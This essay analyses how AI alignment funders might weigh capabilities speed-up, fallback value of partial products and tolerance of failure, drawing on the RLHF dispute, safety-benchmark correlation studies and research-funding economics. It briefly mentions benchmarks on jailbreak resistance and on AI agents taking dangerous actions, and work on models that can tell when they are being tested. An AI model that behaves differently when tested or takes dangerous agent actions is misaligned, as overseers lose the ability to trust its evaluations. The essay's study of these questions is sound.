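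Hendrycks and Mazeika answer two common arguments for advancing capabilities. One is that researchers need more capable systems to study long-term safety problems. They reply that many neglected problems can be studied without such systems, and that safety researchers can wait for the rest of the field to build them. The other is that a well-intentioned group should race to build strong AI before anyone else. They doubt that a group could reliably keep such a lead, or that racing would reduce risk more than spending the same resources on safety.

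Hendrycks and Mazeika advise researchers to apply a practical test by measuring how much a method improves the safety goal and whether it also improves general performance, such as accuracy at classifying ordinary images. Their example is anomaly detection, which flags inputs unlike those a model has seen before. More accurate models tend to be better at it, but some methods improve it without substantially improving accuracy.

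Hendrycks and Mazeika also suggest improving what they loosely call a safety-capabilities ratio. This is a sensible goal for the whole field, but a funder shouldn't rank grants by dividing benefit by harm. A product with a benefit of 1 and a harm of 0.1 has a ratio of 10 but a net value of only 0.9, while one with a benefit of 20 and a harm of 8 has a ratio of 2.5 and a net value of 12.

### The dispute over training with human feedback

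The best-known test of this advice is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christiano worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, partly because he considered it a first step toward supervising systems that people can't easily evaluate. OpenAI later used it in training ChatGPT, whose success drew enormous investment into AI.

Christiano still thinks the work was worthwhile. Researchers can't easily study how a basic solution fails until someone has built it, and more ambitious proposals such as debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge, use many of the same parts. He expects safety research to contribute only a small share of capabilities progress, since safety researchers are few and aren't trying to speed it up. He also argues that holding back useful techniques leads to a more abrupt jump later, when people realize how capable the models already were.

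He put numbers on the harm, which is rare in this debate. His "wild" guess was that all his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He added that bringing a ChatGPT-style awakening forward by a week did no major harm, because so little work to reduce AI risk was happening each week in 2018. The same argument would be much weaker for a grant made in 2026.

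Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum where Christiano published the post, thought the harm was much larger. He estimated that ChatGPT had increased investment in AI by about $10 billion and attributed at least half of that increase to RLHF. Christiano replied that other factors mattered much more. He said that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly with ordinary users and made it easy for many people to try, and that the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought a model trained on good example conversations would have had a very similar effect.

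Habryka and Christiano resolved part of their disagreement by comparing definitions. Habryka was counting $200–500 billion of total AI investment in 2023, including spending within large technology companies, so $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%, which Christiano could accept. Christiano then estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by 1–4 weeks. Habryka estimated 8–16 weeks, because he expected the new money to go more directly toward building very powerful systems and worried about a race between Google and Microsoft.

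At 20 units a day, Christiano's range for ChatGPT comes to $14–56 million of harm and Habryka's to $112–224 million. Both ranges are for the release of a product, and only part of that harm would be attributed to RLHF. Two well-informed people who had discussed the details at length still disagreed widely about a single past event. A funder forecasting the effect of an unfinished component should expect to be less accurate.

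The evidence on how much RLHF mattered was hard to interpret. OpenAI had released two similar models, one of which used RLHF in a narrower sense than the other. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed real but modest differences between them, though the models may also have differed in training data. Habryka later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved erratically and which he believed Microsoft had trained without RLHF. Another participant replied that Microsoft had probably just trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not.

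Another critic argued that Christiano's work on RLHF made no difference if other people would have developed it anyway, and did harm if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that doing things sooner matters even when they are inevitable, and that a harm has to be weighed against the benefits. He is right on both points, but the first also applies to harms. If his work made RLHF available a year early, it let safety research start sooner, but it also gave AI companies RLHF a year early.

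*Capabilities ∩ alignment research* goes further than Christiano and encourages work that advances both fields at once. It argues that money, competition and researchers' own interests make capabilities research very hard to slow, and that safety work has more influence when it reaches the leading models. However, the difficulty of slowing capabilities research only raises *r* and doesn't make the remaining speed-up harmless. The argument is more convincing when applied to people who already work on capabilities. If a grant moves such a person from a project that serves only capabilities to one that serves both goals, the harm may be zero or even negative.

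Christiano is willing to accept a small speed-up in AI capabilities for a larger gain in safety. For a funder, this is a better rule than a ban because it follows from the formula for net fallback value. But it works only if somebody estimates both the speed-up and the safety gain, and most grant applicants will be much more specific about the safety gain.

### Whether anyone can sort research by its effects

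Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, doubts that people can classify individual pieces of research as alignment or capabilities by predicting their effects. Important discoveries tend to be useful in many areas, often in ways that become clear only later. Darwin's study of barnacles and finches, for example, led him to principles that apply to all living things. A better understanding of neural networks would probably also have many uses.

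Researchers also disagree about which effects are good. Someone who thinks alignment is extremely hard may regard most current safety research as useless or harmful, while Christiano defends much of it. Ngo argues that most machine-learning research improves performance on narrow tasks and belongs in neither category.

Ngo instead proposes judging research by whether it focuses on a system's worst behavior rather than its average behavior, and whether it tries to understand the system's internal reasoning scientifically rather than only adjust what the system does. A commenter preferred to classify research by the researcher's goals, but Ngo objected that grants would then go to people who had learned to say the right things. The commenter agreed that grantmakers should judge whether the research looks useful for alignment, whatever the applicant's intentions.

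Ngo's objection is strong for a new theory of neural networks, where *d* could be almost anything, but weaker for a finished component. When stage 1 ends, the reviewer can examine a particular world model and ask engineers whether they would use it. The funder should therefore make only a rough estimate of the harm before the grant and a better one before anything is released. Ngo's two traits help with the rough estimate, since a tool for finding rare failures is less likely to interest a company's product team than a method that improves every answer.

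### The 2024 study of safety benchmarks

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart, Hendrycks and colleagues (2024) asked whether common safety benchmarks measure anything apart from general ability. They collected several dozen language models' scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They then gave each model a single capabilities score, using the weighted combination of test scores that varied most across the models. This capabilities score captured about 71% of the variation in test scores among chat models.

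Next, they calculated the Spearman correlation between the capabilities score and each safety benchmark. This measures how similarly the two rank the same models, from 100% for the same order to −100% for the reverse. They scored every safety benchmark so that a higher number meant a safer model.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
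| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Avoiding discrimination in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

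For comparison, the capabilities tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Around half of the safety benchmarks were strongly correlated with capabilities or computing power, so a company could raise its safety scores just by training a bigger model. Ren and colleagues use the term *safetywashing* for presenting such gains as progress on safety, and they list the wish to please grantmakers as one cause.

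Small choices in scoring could change the result. The Brier score, which rewards a model for correct answers as well as for appropriate confidence, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy when Ren and colleagues compared chat models. A measure of appropriate confidence alone had a correlation of only 20.1%.

The models in the study are now several generations old, and results from later tests are less consistent. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily AI agents take dangerous actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular measure of general ability. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which concerns human rights in people's daily lives, compared models within the same family. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on safety.

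Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Safety, or Just Capability?* how unstable such correlations can be. In one of their benchmarks, a model judges whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. Across 20 models, average accuracy on safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with scores on a test of general knowledge. For accuracy on the safe records alone, the correlation was 0.16, but it had been 0.85 across the first nine models they tested.

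The word "safety" also covers different things. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked the models differently. Accuracy on BBQ, a popular test of bias, tracked reasoning tests more closely than it tracked other bias tests. This fits earlier results from Ren and colleagues, who found a correlation of 76.8% for BBQ questions with a clear answer and −37.3% for ambiguous ones.

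These correlations describe how existing models differ, mostly because companies trained them with different amounts of data and computing power. They don't measure *d*, which depends on how a paper changes what companies build next. A new set of exam questions could correlate almost perfectly with capabilities without speeding them up, because it only measures the models. A technique for resisting jailbreaks could improve scores on a benchmark that correlates negatively with capabilities and still contain a trick that makes all training cheaper. Correlations also have no units of time, so a paper with a correlation of 80% could speed up capabilities by an hour or a month.

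A high correlation is more informative about the benefit. If bigger models will do better on a safety benchmark anyway, a grant that raises today's scores may only bring that improvement slightly sooner. Ren and colleagues similarly advise safety researchers to concentrate on problems that will remain as models grow.

The test Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend comes closer to measuring *d*, because it compares the same model with and without the new method. If the method also improves general performance, the funder can convert the gain into an equivalent amount of computing power and then into days. The funder still has to guess how many companies will adopt the method and when they would have found something similar.

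### How funders handle the risk

The US National Science Foundation excluded proposals from its program on safe machine learning if they improved safety mainly by improving ordinary performance, such as accuracy on standard tasks. This rule is easy to apply and protects against the simplest kind of safetywashing. But one critic pointed out that it doesn't clearly exclude research that makes a model more aware of its own situation, or tools that turn out to be more useful for capabilities than for safety.

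The rule could also get both of the earlier examples wrong. It might admit the world model, whose safety benefit is unrelated to standard tasks, even though its net value is −2. It might reject a training method that makes models safer and more accurate, even with a benefit of 20 and a harm of 8.

The Long-Term Future Fund, now closing, relied on its managers' judgment about the risk of speeding up AI capabilities. One of them wrote in 2023 that the managers were conscious of the risk and flagged it in individual applications, but weighed it against other goals. The same manager doubted that any action to improve the long-term future could have much more than a 60–70% chance of doing good overall, and admitted that the fund had not kept good track of grants that did harm. Without a good record of those grants, the managers could not easily learn whether their judgments were right.

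Another manager argued that rejecting applicants can also speed up capabilities. Some people who wanted to do independent safety research were interviewing for capabilities jobs at AI companies because they needed a salary. If a rejected applicant would take such a job, the funder should subtract the resulting speed-up from the harm of making the grant. This comparison matters most for trained people, the hardest fallback product to withhold. A grantee who learns a lot and then joins a capabilities team may do more harm than anything the project published, unless they would have joined anyway.

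A penalty calculated with the formula above would make these judgments easier to compare, but no major alignment funder seems to publish one. A funder could use a single value of *c* for every grant, much as some governments use one estimate of the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide. Reviewers would then estimate only *d* and *r* for each product. If the funder recorded *d* and *r* separately, someone who thought a day was worth 100 units instead of 20 could redo the calculation.

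The main danger of a penalty is false precision. Suppose a reviewer's best guess for the harm is 8, but the true figure is equally likely to be ten times smaller or ten times larger. The average of 0.8 and 80 is 40.4, and the formula should use that average. A funder who enters 8 instead will approve too many risky products. Choosing products partly for their low estimated harm makes this worse, because the lowest estimates of harm tend to be too low, just as the highest estimates of benefit tend to be too high.

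Most grants don't need the full calculation. If the component clearly wouldn't make AI models better at tasks in general, or a leading company clearly wouldn't use it, the reviewer can enter a harm of zero. Otherwise, the funder should estimate the harm, show the estimate to someone who trains large models but has no stake in the grant, and settle the terms of release before paying for stage 1.

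## How much weight fallback value should carry between grants

Suppose the funder can afford the power-grid grant or a rival, but not both. The power-grid grant costs 4 units for stage 1 and has a 20% chance of needing another 10, so its expected cost is 6. The rival is a pure theory project with the same expected cost. The theory is useless until it is complete, so it has no fallback value, and the funder puts its net value at 4.

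| Treatment of the world model's fallback value | Power-grid grant | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Full estimate of 6 | 4.86 | 4 |
| Corrected for overestimation, to 2.8 | 3.87 | 4 |
| Ignored | 3 | 4 |
| Harm of 8 subtracted from the full estimate | 2.38 | 4 |

The power-grid grant wins only in the first row. Nothing about the safety guarantee itself changes from row to row.

### A ranking that turns on a guess

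With a fallback value of *S*, the power-grid grant is worth 3 + 0.31 × *S*, so it beats the rival if *S* is above about 3.2. The estimate of *S* was 4 units for each year of the simulator's lead over its competitors, so the lead has to last nearly ten months for the power-grid grant to rank first. A reasonable default for software was a lead of six to twelve months. Two reviewers could therefore choose leads within that range and rank the grants in opposite orders.

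The harm from faster AI capabilities is even harder to estimate. With the invented values used earlier, a one-day speed-up did 8 units of harm. A speed-up of about eight hours would put the rival ahead, and nobody can forecast the effect of an unfinished component to within eight hours.

The core payoffs are guesses too. Before costs, the rival's expected benefit is 10 units, all from its core payoff, while the power-grid grant gets 9 units from its core payoff and the rest of its benefit from fallback value. If the funder corrects *S* to 2.8 and also cuts both core payoffs by 40%, the power-grid grant is worth 0.27 units after costs and the rival is worth nothing, so the power-grid grant is ahead again.

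Getting this one choice wrong does little harm. If the fallback value is 6, choosing the rival loses 0.86 units, and if it is zero, choosing the power-grid grant loses 1 unit. But a funder who makes the same mistake across a hundred grants will lose a lot of money and teach applicants which kinds of proposals get funded.

### Full weight, a cap or no weight

The case for giving fallback value full weight is that a unit of safety benefit is worth the same whether it comes from a finished agenda or from the usable parts of a failed one. A funder who counts only half of the fallback value will sometimes reject the grant that would do more good. If the funder has already corrected the estimate for uncertainty, halving the corrected 2.8 would discount it twice for the same uncertainty.

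This argument is right about honest errors, but the correction does not protect the funder from exaggeration. An applicant who raises each of the four inputs by a quarter increases the claim from 6 to 14.6. The correction shrinks that to about 4.5, so the grant appears to be worth 4.4 and beats the rival, although an honest applicant with the same simulator would have lost.

A cap deals with this. If fallback value can add at most 10% of a grant's expected cost, the power-grid grant gets 0.6 for it and scores 3.6, however enthusiastic the applicant is. But a simulator really worth 6 also gets only 0.6. The funder can reduce this problem by lifting the cap for claims it can check, for instance when four groups already use a prototype.

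Some funders might prefer to use fallback value only as a tie-breaker between grants that are otherwise close. This sounds modest, but it can produce rankings that go in a circle. Suppose the funder treats a gap of up to 0.5 units as a tie:

| Grant | Value without fallback | Fallback value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2 |
| B | 3.4 | 1 |
| C | 3.8 | 0 |

A beats B on the tie-breaker and B beats C the same way, but C beats A outright because the gap between them is 0.8. The winner then depends on which pair the funder compares first. A cap avoids this problem because every grant still gets a single score.

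The case for giving fallback value no weight depends less on measurement than on the view, held by some alignment researchers, that most partial products leave the central problem untouched. On that view, funding them has almost no bearing on whether AI turns out safe.

### The dispute over partial results

John Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, accuses most of the field of "streetlighting", after the joke about a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. He imagines two new researchers with short grants. Alice works on getting an AI system to report what it knows, realizes after a few months that she is making no headway, and switches to another field. Bob works on debate between AI systems and produces some toy results. He feels he is making progress, so he continues, and funders keep paying him. Wentworth thinks Bob has made no progress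 on any problem that matters for survival, but his output is easier to measure than his impact.

In a grant application, Bob's toy results would count as fallback value. Alice's clearer understanding of why her problem is hard might be worth more to other researchers, but she has nothing to show unless she writes it up. A funder who gives weight to fallback value should therefore explicitly ask for negative results.

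Wentworth concedes that his selection story doesn't prove that easy work is the wrong work. He assumes it is and cites arguments made elsewhere, including an essay by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Soares expects that an AI system's abilities may at some point generalize far beyond its training (a "sharp left turn"), and that alignment techniques developed on earlier systems will fail at that point. If he is right, a tool that works well on today's models could have many users and still be worthless when it is needed most.

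Paul Christiano replied that Soares had not said concretely enough why existing techniques would fail. Christiano prefers to find the hardest difficulty he can describe precisely, work on it and learn from the result. He compared this to cryptography, where a better way of distributing keys stops one kind of attack without making communication secure in general. On this view, partial results add up. Wentworth objected that stating the problem precisely may be the hard part, in which case researchers who work only on precisely stated problems will never reach it.

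Google DeepMind's interpretability team is among the defenders of pragmatic research. Its *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* urges more researchers to follow the team's 2025 switch to practical problems and proxy tasks. Neel Nanda (2025), who leads the team, cites Anthropic's work on models that can tell when someone is testing them in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. In that work, the simple method of steering the model by adjusting its internal activity did better than more complex ones. Nanda used to think interpretability had a small chance of mattering enormously, and now thinks it has a large chance of mattering moderately.

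*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that researchers can't pursue understanding and better scores side by side, because work on scores displaces work on understanding. Its example is a type of tool that describes a model's internal activity in words. Nobody can trace which part of the activity produced a given description, and the tool may describe thoughts the model never had. Holmstrom and Milgrom used their model to raise the same worry about measured tasks displacing unmeasured ones. It also applies to fallback products, which are usually the measured part of a grant.

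Some of this disagreement is factual, and the funder can include that part in the estimate. Suppose the simulator helps only if alignment is easy enough for the gains from partial tools to accumulate, and the funder gives that a probability *h*. The fallback value is then 6*h*, and the power-grid grant beats the rival if *h* is above 54%. Giving fallback value no weight means setting *h* at zero, which is a very confident position on a question that divides experts. A funder who leans toward Soares's view should write down 20% or 30%, so that others can see and challenge the assumption.

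The time left before dangerous AI systems arrive also matters, though it doesn't clearly favor either side. If they are three years away, a theory that needs ten years has no core payoff, but people could use the simulator next year. One commenter on Wentworth's essay thought streetlighting would eventually solve the field's real problems, but only after a very long time. Anyone who expects to have that time should be fairly willing to accept partial results. But ambitious theory also needs time, and Kidd listed a later arrival of advanced AI among the cases in which PIBBSS's speculative research might matter.

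The disagreement about method is harder to quantify. In the discussion of Kidd's grant, Adam Scholl doubted that Darwin, Carnot or Shannon would have described their work as depending on quick feedback from existing systems. Lucas Teixeira, research director of PIBBSS, replied that he would be surprised if Carnot and Shannon had not benefited from the practical engineering of their day. Both claims could be true, and a few famous successes can't settle how often each method works, because theorists whose work led nowhere are mostly forgotten.

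Another participant in the debate over Wentworth's essay argued that researchers often say their work will form part of a larger solution without knowing what that solution will look like. Designing a part to fit an unknown whole is itself difficult, and in this participant's view most researchers have not worked on that problem. A funder should therefore be wary of a component whose only named user is a future agenda. The simulator is in a better position because eight existing groups could use it unchanged.

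Reviewers disagreed about Wentworth's essay. One called much of what he describes "correct prioritization by tractability" and said he was wrong about checkable facts, such as the technical background of MATS researchers. Another found his account insightful but thought researchers with good taste can do excellent work by following their curiosity, without aiming at the whole problem. If so, some of the best research may look like a by-product.

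### How applicants respond

Applicants adapt to funding criteria. If fallback value counts in full, the easiest way to improve an application is to add an early product with visible users. Teams working on a proof that is useless until its last step have no such product, so they will either lose grants to other applicants or add a software tool they don't much want to build.

Suppose the power-grid team moves some effort from the verifier to the simulator. The claimed fallback value rises from 6 to 9, but the verifier's chance of success after a good review falls from 45% to 40%. At the claimed values, the grant's value rises slightly, from 4.86 to 4.88. If the simulator is worth only half of what the team claims in either version, the change reduces the grant's value from 3.93 to 3.44. The chance of a complete safety guarantee also falls, from 9% to 8%.

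The evidence that this happens in alignment research is anecdotal. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, Kidd observed that the main technical funders had moved toward applied research, and he worried that PIBBSS was moving toward mainstream interpretability. He thought the move might bring in more funding but would still be a mistake. Teixeira denied that PIBBSS had abandoned its original focus. A critic of Open Philanthropy complained more broadly that it funds research whose progress outsiders can easily assess, and that some people who would rather do theory take other work because that is where the jobs are. Neither account shows that counting fallback value caused the shift, and no major funder is known to count it formally. But both suggest that researchers move toward work that gets funded, which the argument depends on.

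### What is known about tolerating failure

Rewarding fallback products is one way to make failure less painful for researchers. Another is not to punish them for failing, and economists have studied that approach much more closely.

Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, models a worker over two periods. In each one, the worker can shirk, use a known method or try a new one. Let *k* be the known method's chance of success, *n* the new method's chance at first, and *s* its chance once it has succeeded. If the methods cost the same, the new one is worth trying when

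*n* ≥ *k* − *k*(*s* − *k*) / (1 + *s* − *k*).

If *k* is 50% and *s* is 80%, the new method is worth trying as long as its initial chance of success is at least 38.5%. The worker accepts worse odds in the first period because a success would reveal a better method for the second.

In the first period, though, the known method is still more likely to succeed, so a bonus for early success encourages the worker to stick with it. Manso finds that the best contract for exploration tolerates early failure, or even rewards it, and pays well for later success. A worker who succeeds only later can earn more than one who succeeds only early. The threat of dismissal discourages shirking but also makes the known method more attractive. In a laboratory experiment by Manso and Florian Ederer, people who were paid well for later success and not penalized for early failure explored more than people on fixed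 wages or ordinary performance pay.

Manso's model is a reason against renewing grants for producing something usable in the first year, because that pays teams a bonus for early success. Funders do less damage if they credit the usable product when comparing applications, then leave the team alone until the agreed review.

The best-known field evidence comes from medicine. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared two groups of elite American life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity, appointed the 73 investigators in the first group between 1993 and 1995. It funded most of them for five years at a time, let them change direction freely and reviewed them leniently the first time. The second group was 393 winners of early-career prizes who relied mainly on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government funder, whose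 typical grants lasted three years and paid for a specific project.

After adjusting for differences between the groups, Azoulay and colleagues estimated that a Howard Hughes appointment increased a scientist's output of papers by 39% and of papers in the most-cited 1% by about 97%. The appointed scientists also had 35% more "flops", papers with a lower citation ranking than anything they had published before their appointment. One would expect scientists who take bigger risks to have both more hits and more flops. The extra flops would be harder to explain if the institute had only picked people who were about to do well.

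The study has important limits. The institute did not choose its investigators at random, and its judges may have been good at spotting people who were about to try something bold. All the scientists were already exceptional. The investigators also had larger budgets, and they did not publish more papers per dollar than scientists with NIH funding. The study therefore supports giving outstanding researchers time and freedom, but doesn't show that a funder with a fixed budget would get more from doing so. It also doesn't measure whether the failed projects left anything useful behind.

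The institute was tolerant, but it still ended 15.5% of appointments at the first review and 28.3% of the remainder at the second. A scientist's recent output had no detectable effect on the first decision but a clear effect on the second.

### Why tolerance weakens the option to stop

*Innovation and the Financial Guillotine* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) looks at the same question from the investor's side. It models a project with two stages, the first of which reveals how promising the second is. Entrepreneurs who dread failure prefer an investor who will fund the second stage regardless. But that investor has given up the option to abandon the project, and so demands a larger share of any success. The most experimental projects can't offer a large enough share. Investors who want to encourage risk-taking may therefore end up funding safer projects.

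They define a project as more experimental if its first stage reveals more while the average payoff stays the same. The rows below show the effect for the power-grid grant. The verifier's average chance of success is 25% in every row, and only the possible findings of the review differ.

| Verifier's chance after a good or bad review | Funder who always continues | Funder who stops when it should |
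|---|---|---|
| 30% or 20% | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 45% or 5% | 3.8 | 4.86 |
| 50% or 0% | 3.8 | 5.8 |

The funder who always continues prefers the rival, worth 4, in every row, while the funder willing to stop prefers the power-grid grant in the second and third rows, where the first stage is most informative.

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf treat universities and government laboratories as an exception, because these institutions can tolerate failure and fund radical work without needing a profit. Alignment funders don't need a profit either, but this only partly exempts them, because money they spend on a hopeless second stage can't go to another grant. The case for stopping also gets stronger as experiments become cheaper. Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) make this point about startups, and it probably applies to alignment research that AI systems can speed up.

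A funder can stop a project without punishing the people, so these findings conflict less than they seem to. When the Howard Hughes institute ended an appointment, it kept paying the scientist for two years while the laboratory looked for other money. The bridging payment suggested earlier does the same on a smaller scale. If the power-grid team receives 1 unit ($100,000) whenever the funder stops, which happens 80% of the time, the expected cost is 0.8 and the grant is worth 4.06, still slightly more than the rival. With the corrected fallback value, the grant was already worth less than the rival, so the funder would be paying for tolerance with money that the theory work could have used.

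### A separate budget for all-or-nothing agendas

A funder worried about crowding out theory could reserve some of its money for agendas that pay off only when complete. Suppose it can afford two grants and has three good applications. Two are for power-grid work with non-overlapping tools, and the third is for the theory worth 4. If the funder uses a single budget and the full fallback estimates, it chooses both power-grid grants. If it reserves half the money, it chooses one of them and the theory.

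| True fallback value of each tool | Both power-grid grants | One power-grid grant and the theory |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.72 | 8.86 |
| 2.8 | 7.74 | 7.87 |
| 0 | 6 | 7 |

The reserve protects against overestimated fallback value. It loses 0.86 if the estimates are right and gains 1 if the tools are worthless. But a funder who had corrected its estimates to 2.8 would have chosen the theory without a reserve. A reserve therefore helps most when the funder doesn't trust its own corrections, or when it wants theorists to know that they can apply without inventing a by-product. The second reason seems better to me, though no data can yet support that judgment.

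The label "all-or-nothing" is also easy to claim. Having no useful by-products isn't a merit, but an applicant with a weak proposal could present it as ambition. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's work suggests a better criterion, which is how much early results reveal about the final outcome. They point out that investors usually apply one stopping policy to their whole portfolio, even though the best policy varies by project. With a second budget, the funder can have two policies. It could put agendas whose early results reveal little into the reserve and give them long terms, because the option to stop them is worth little. Agendas with an informative halfway point belong in the main budget, where the funder can stop them.

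The reserve would need its own way of choosing grants, since reviewers who look for early products would look for them there too. Evidence from ARPA-E is somewhat encouraging. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* reports that the agency's program directors, who can overrule outside reviewers, tended to fund proposals that reviewers disagreed about and called "creative", with no significant loss in short-term performance. The paper doesn't show that these projects did better in the long run, and energy technology gives quicker feedback than alignment theory.

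One proposal from an online discussion among alignment researchers goes further by giving experienced researchers about five tokens each. Each token would support a person of the researcher's choice for two years, no questions asked. Another participant was skeptical, because grantmakers had already supported many newcomers without getting any field-changing research. The reply was that most of those grants had been too short and too tied to outputs to test the idea. Both sides agreed that the bar should be high, so the funder should be free to leave the reserve unspent in a year without good applications. If the only theory available were worth 1 instead of 4, funding it in place of the second power-grid grant would lose 2.87 units even with the corrected fallback value.

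A funder that tries this should decide in advance how long to wait before judging it. The Howard Hughes investigators' output did not diverge from the comparison group's until four or five years after their appointment, so a review after two years would probably find no effect even if the reserve was working.
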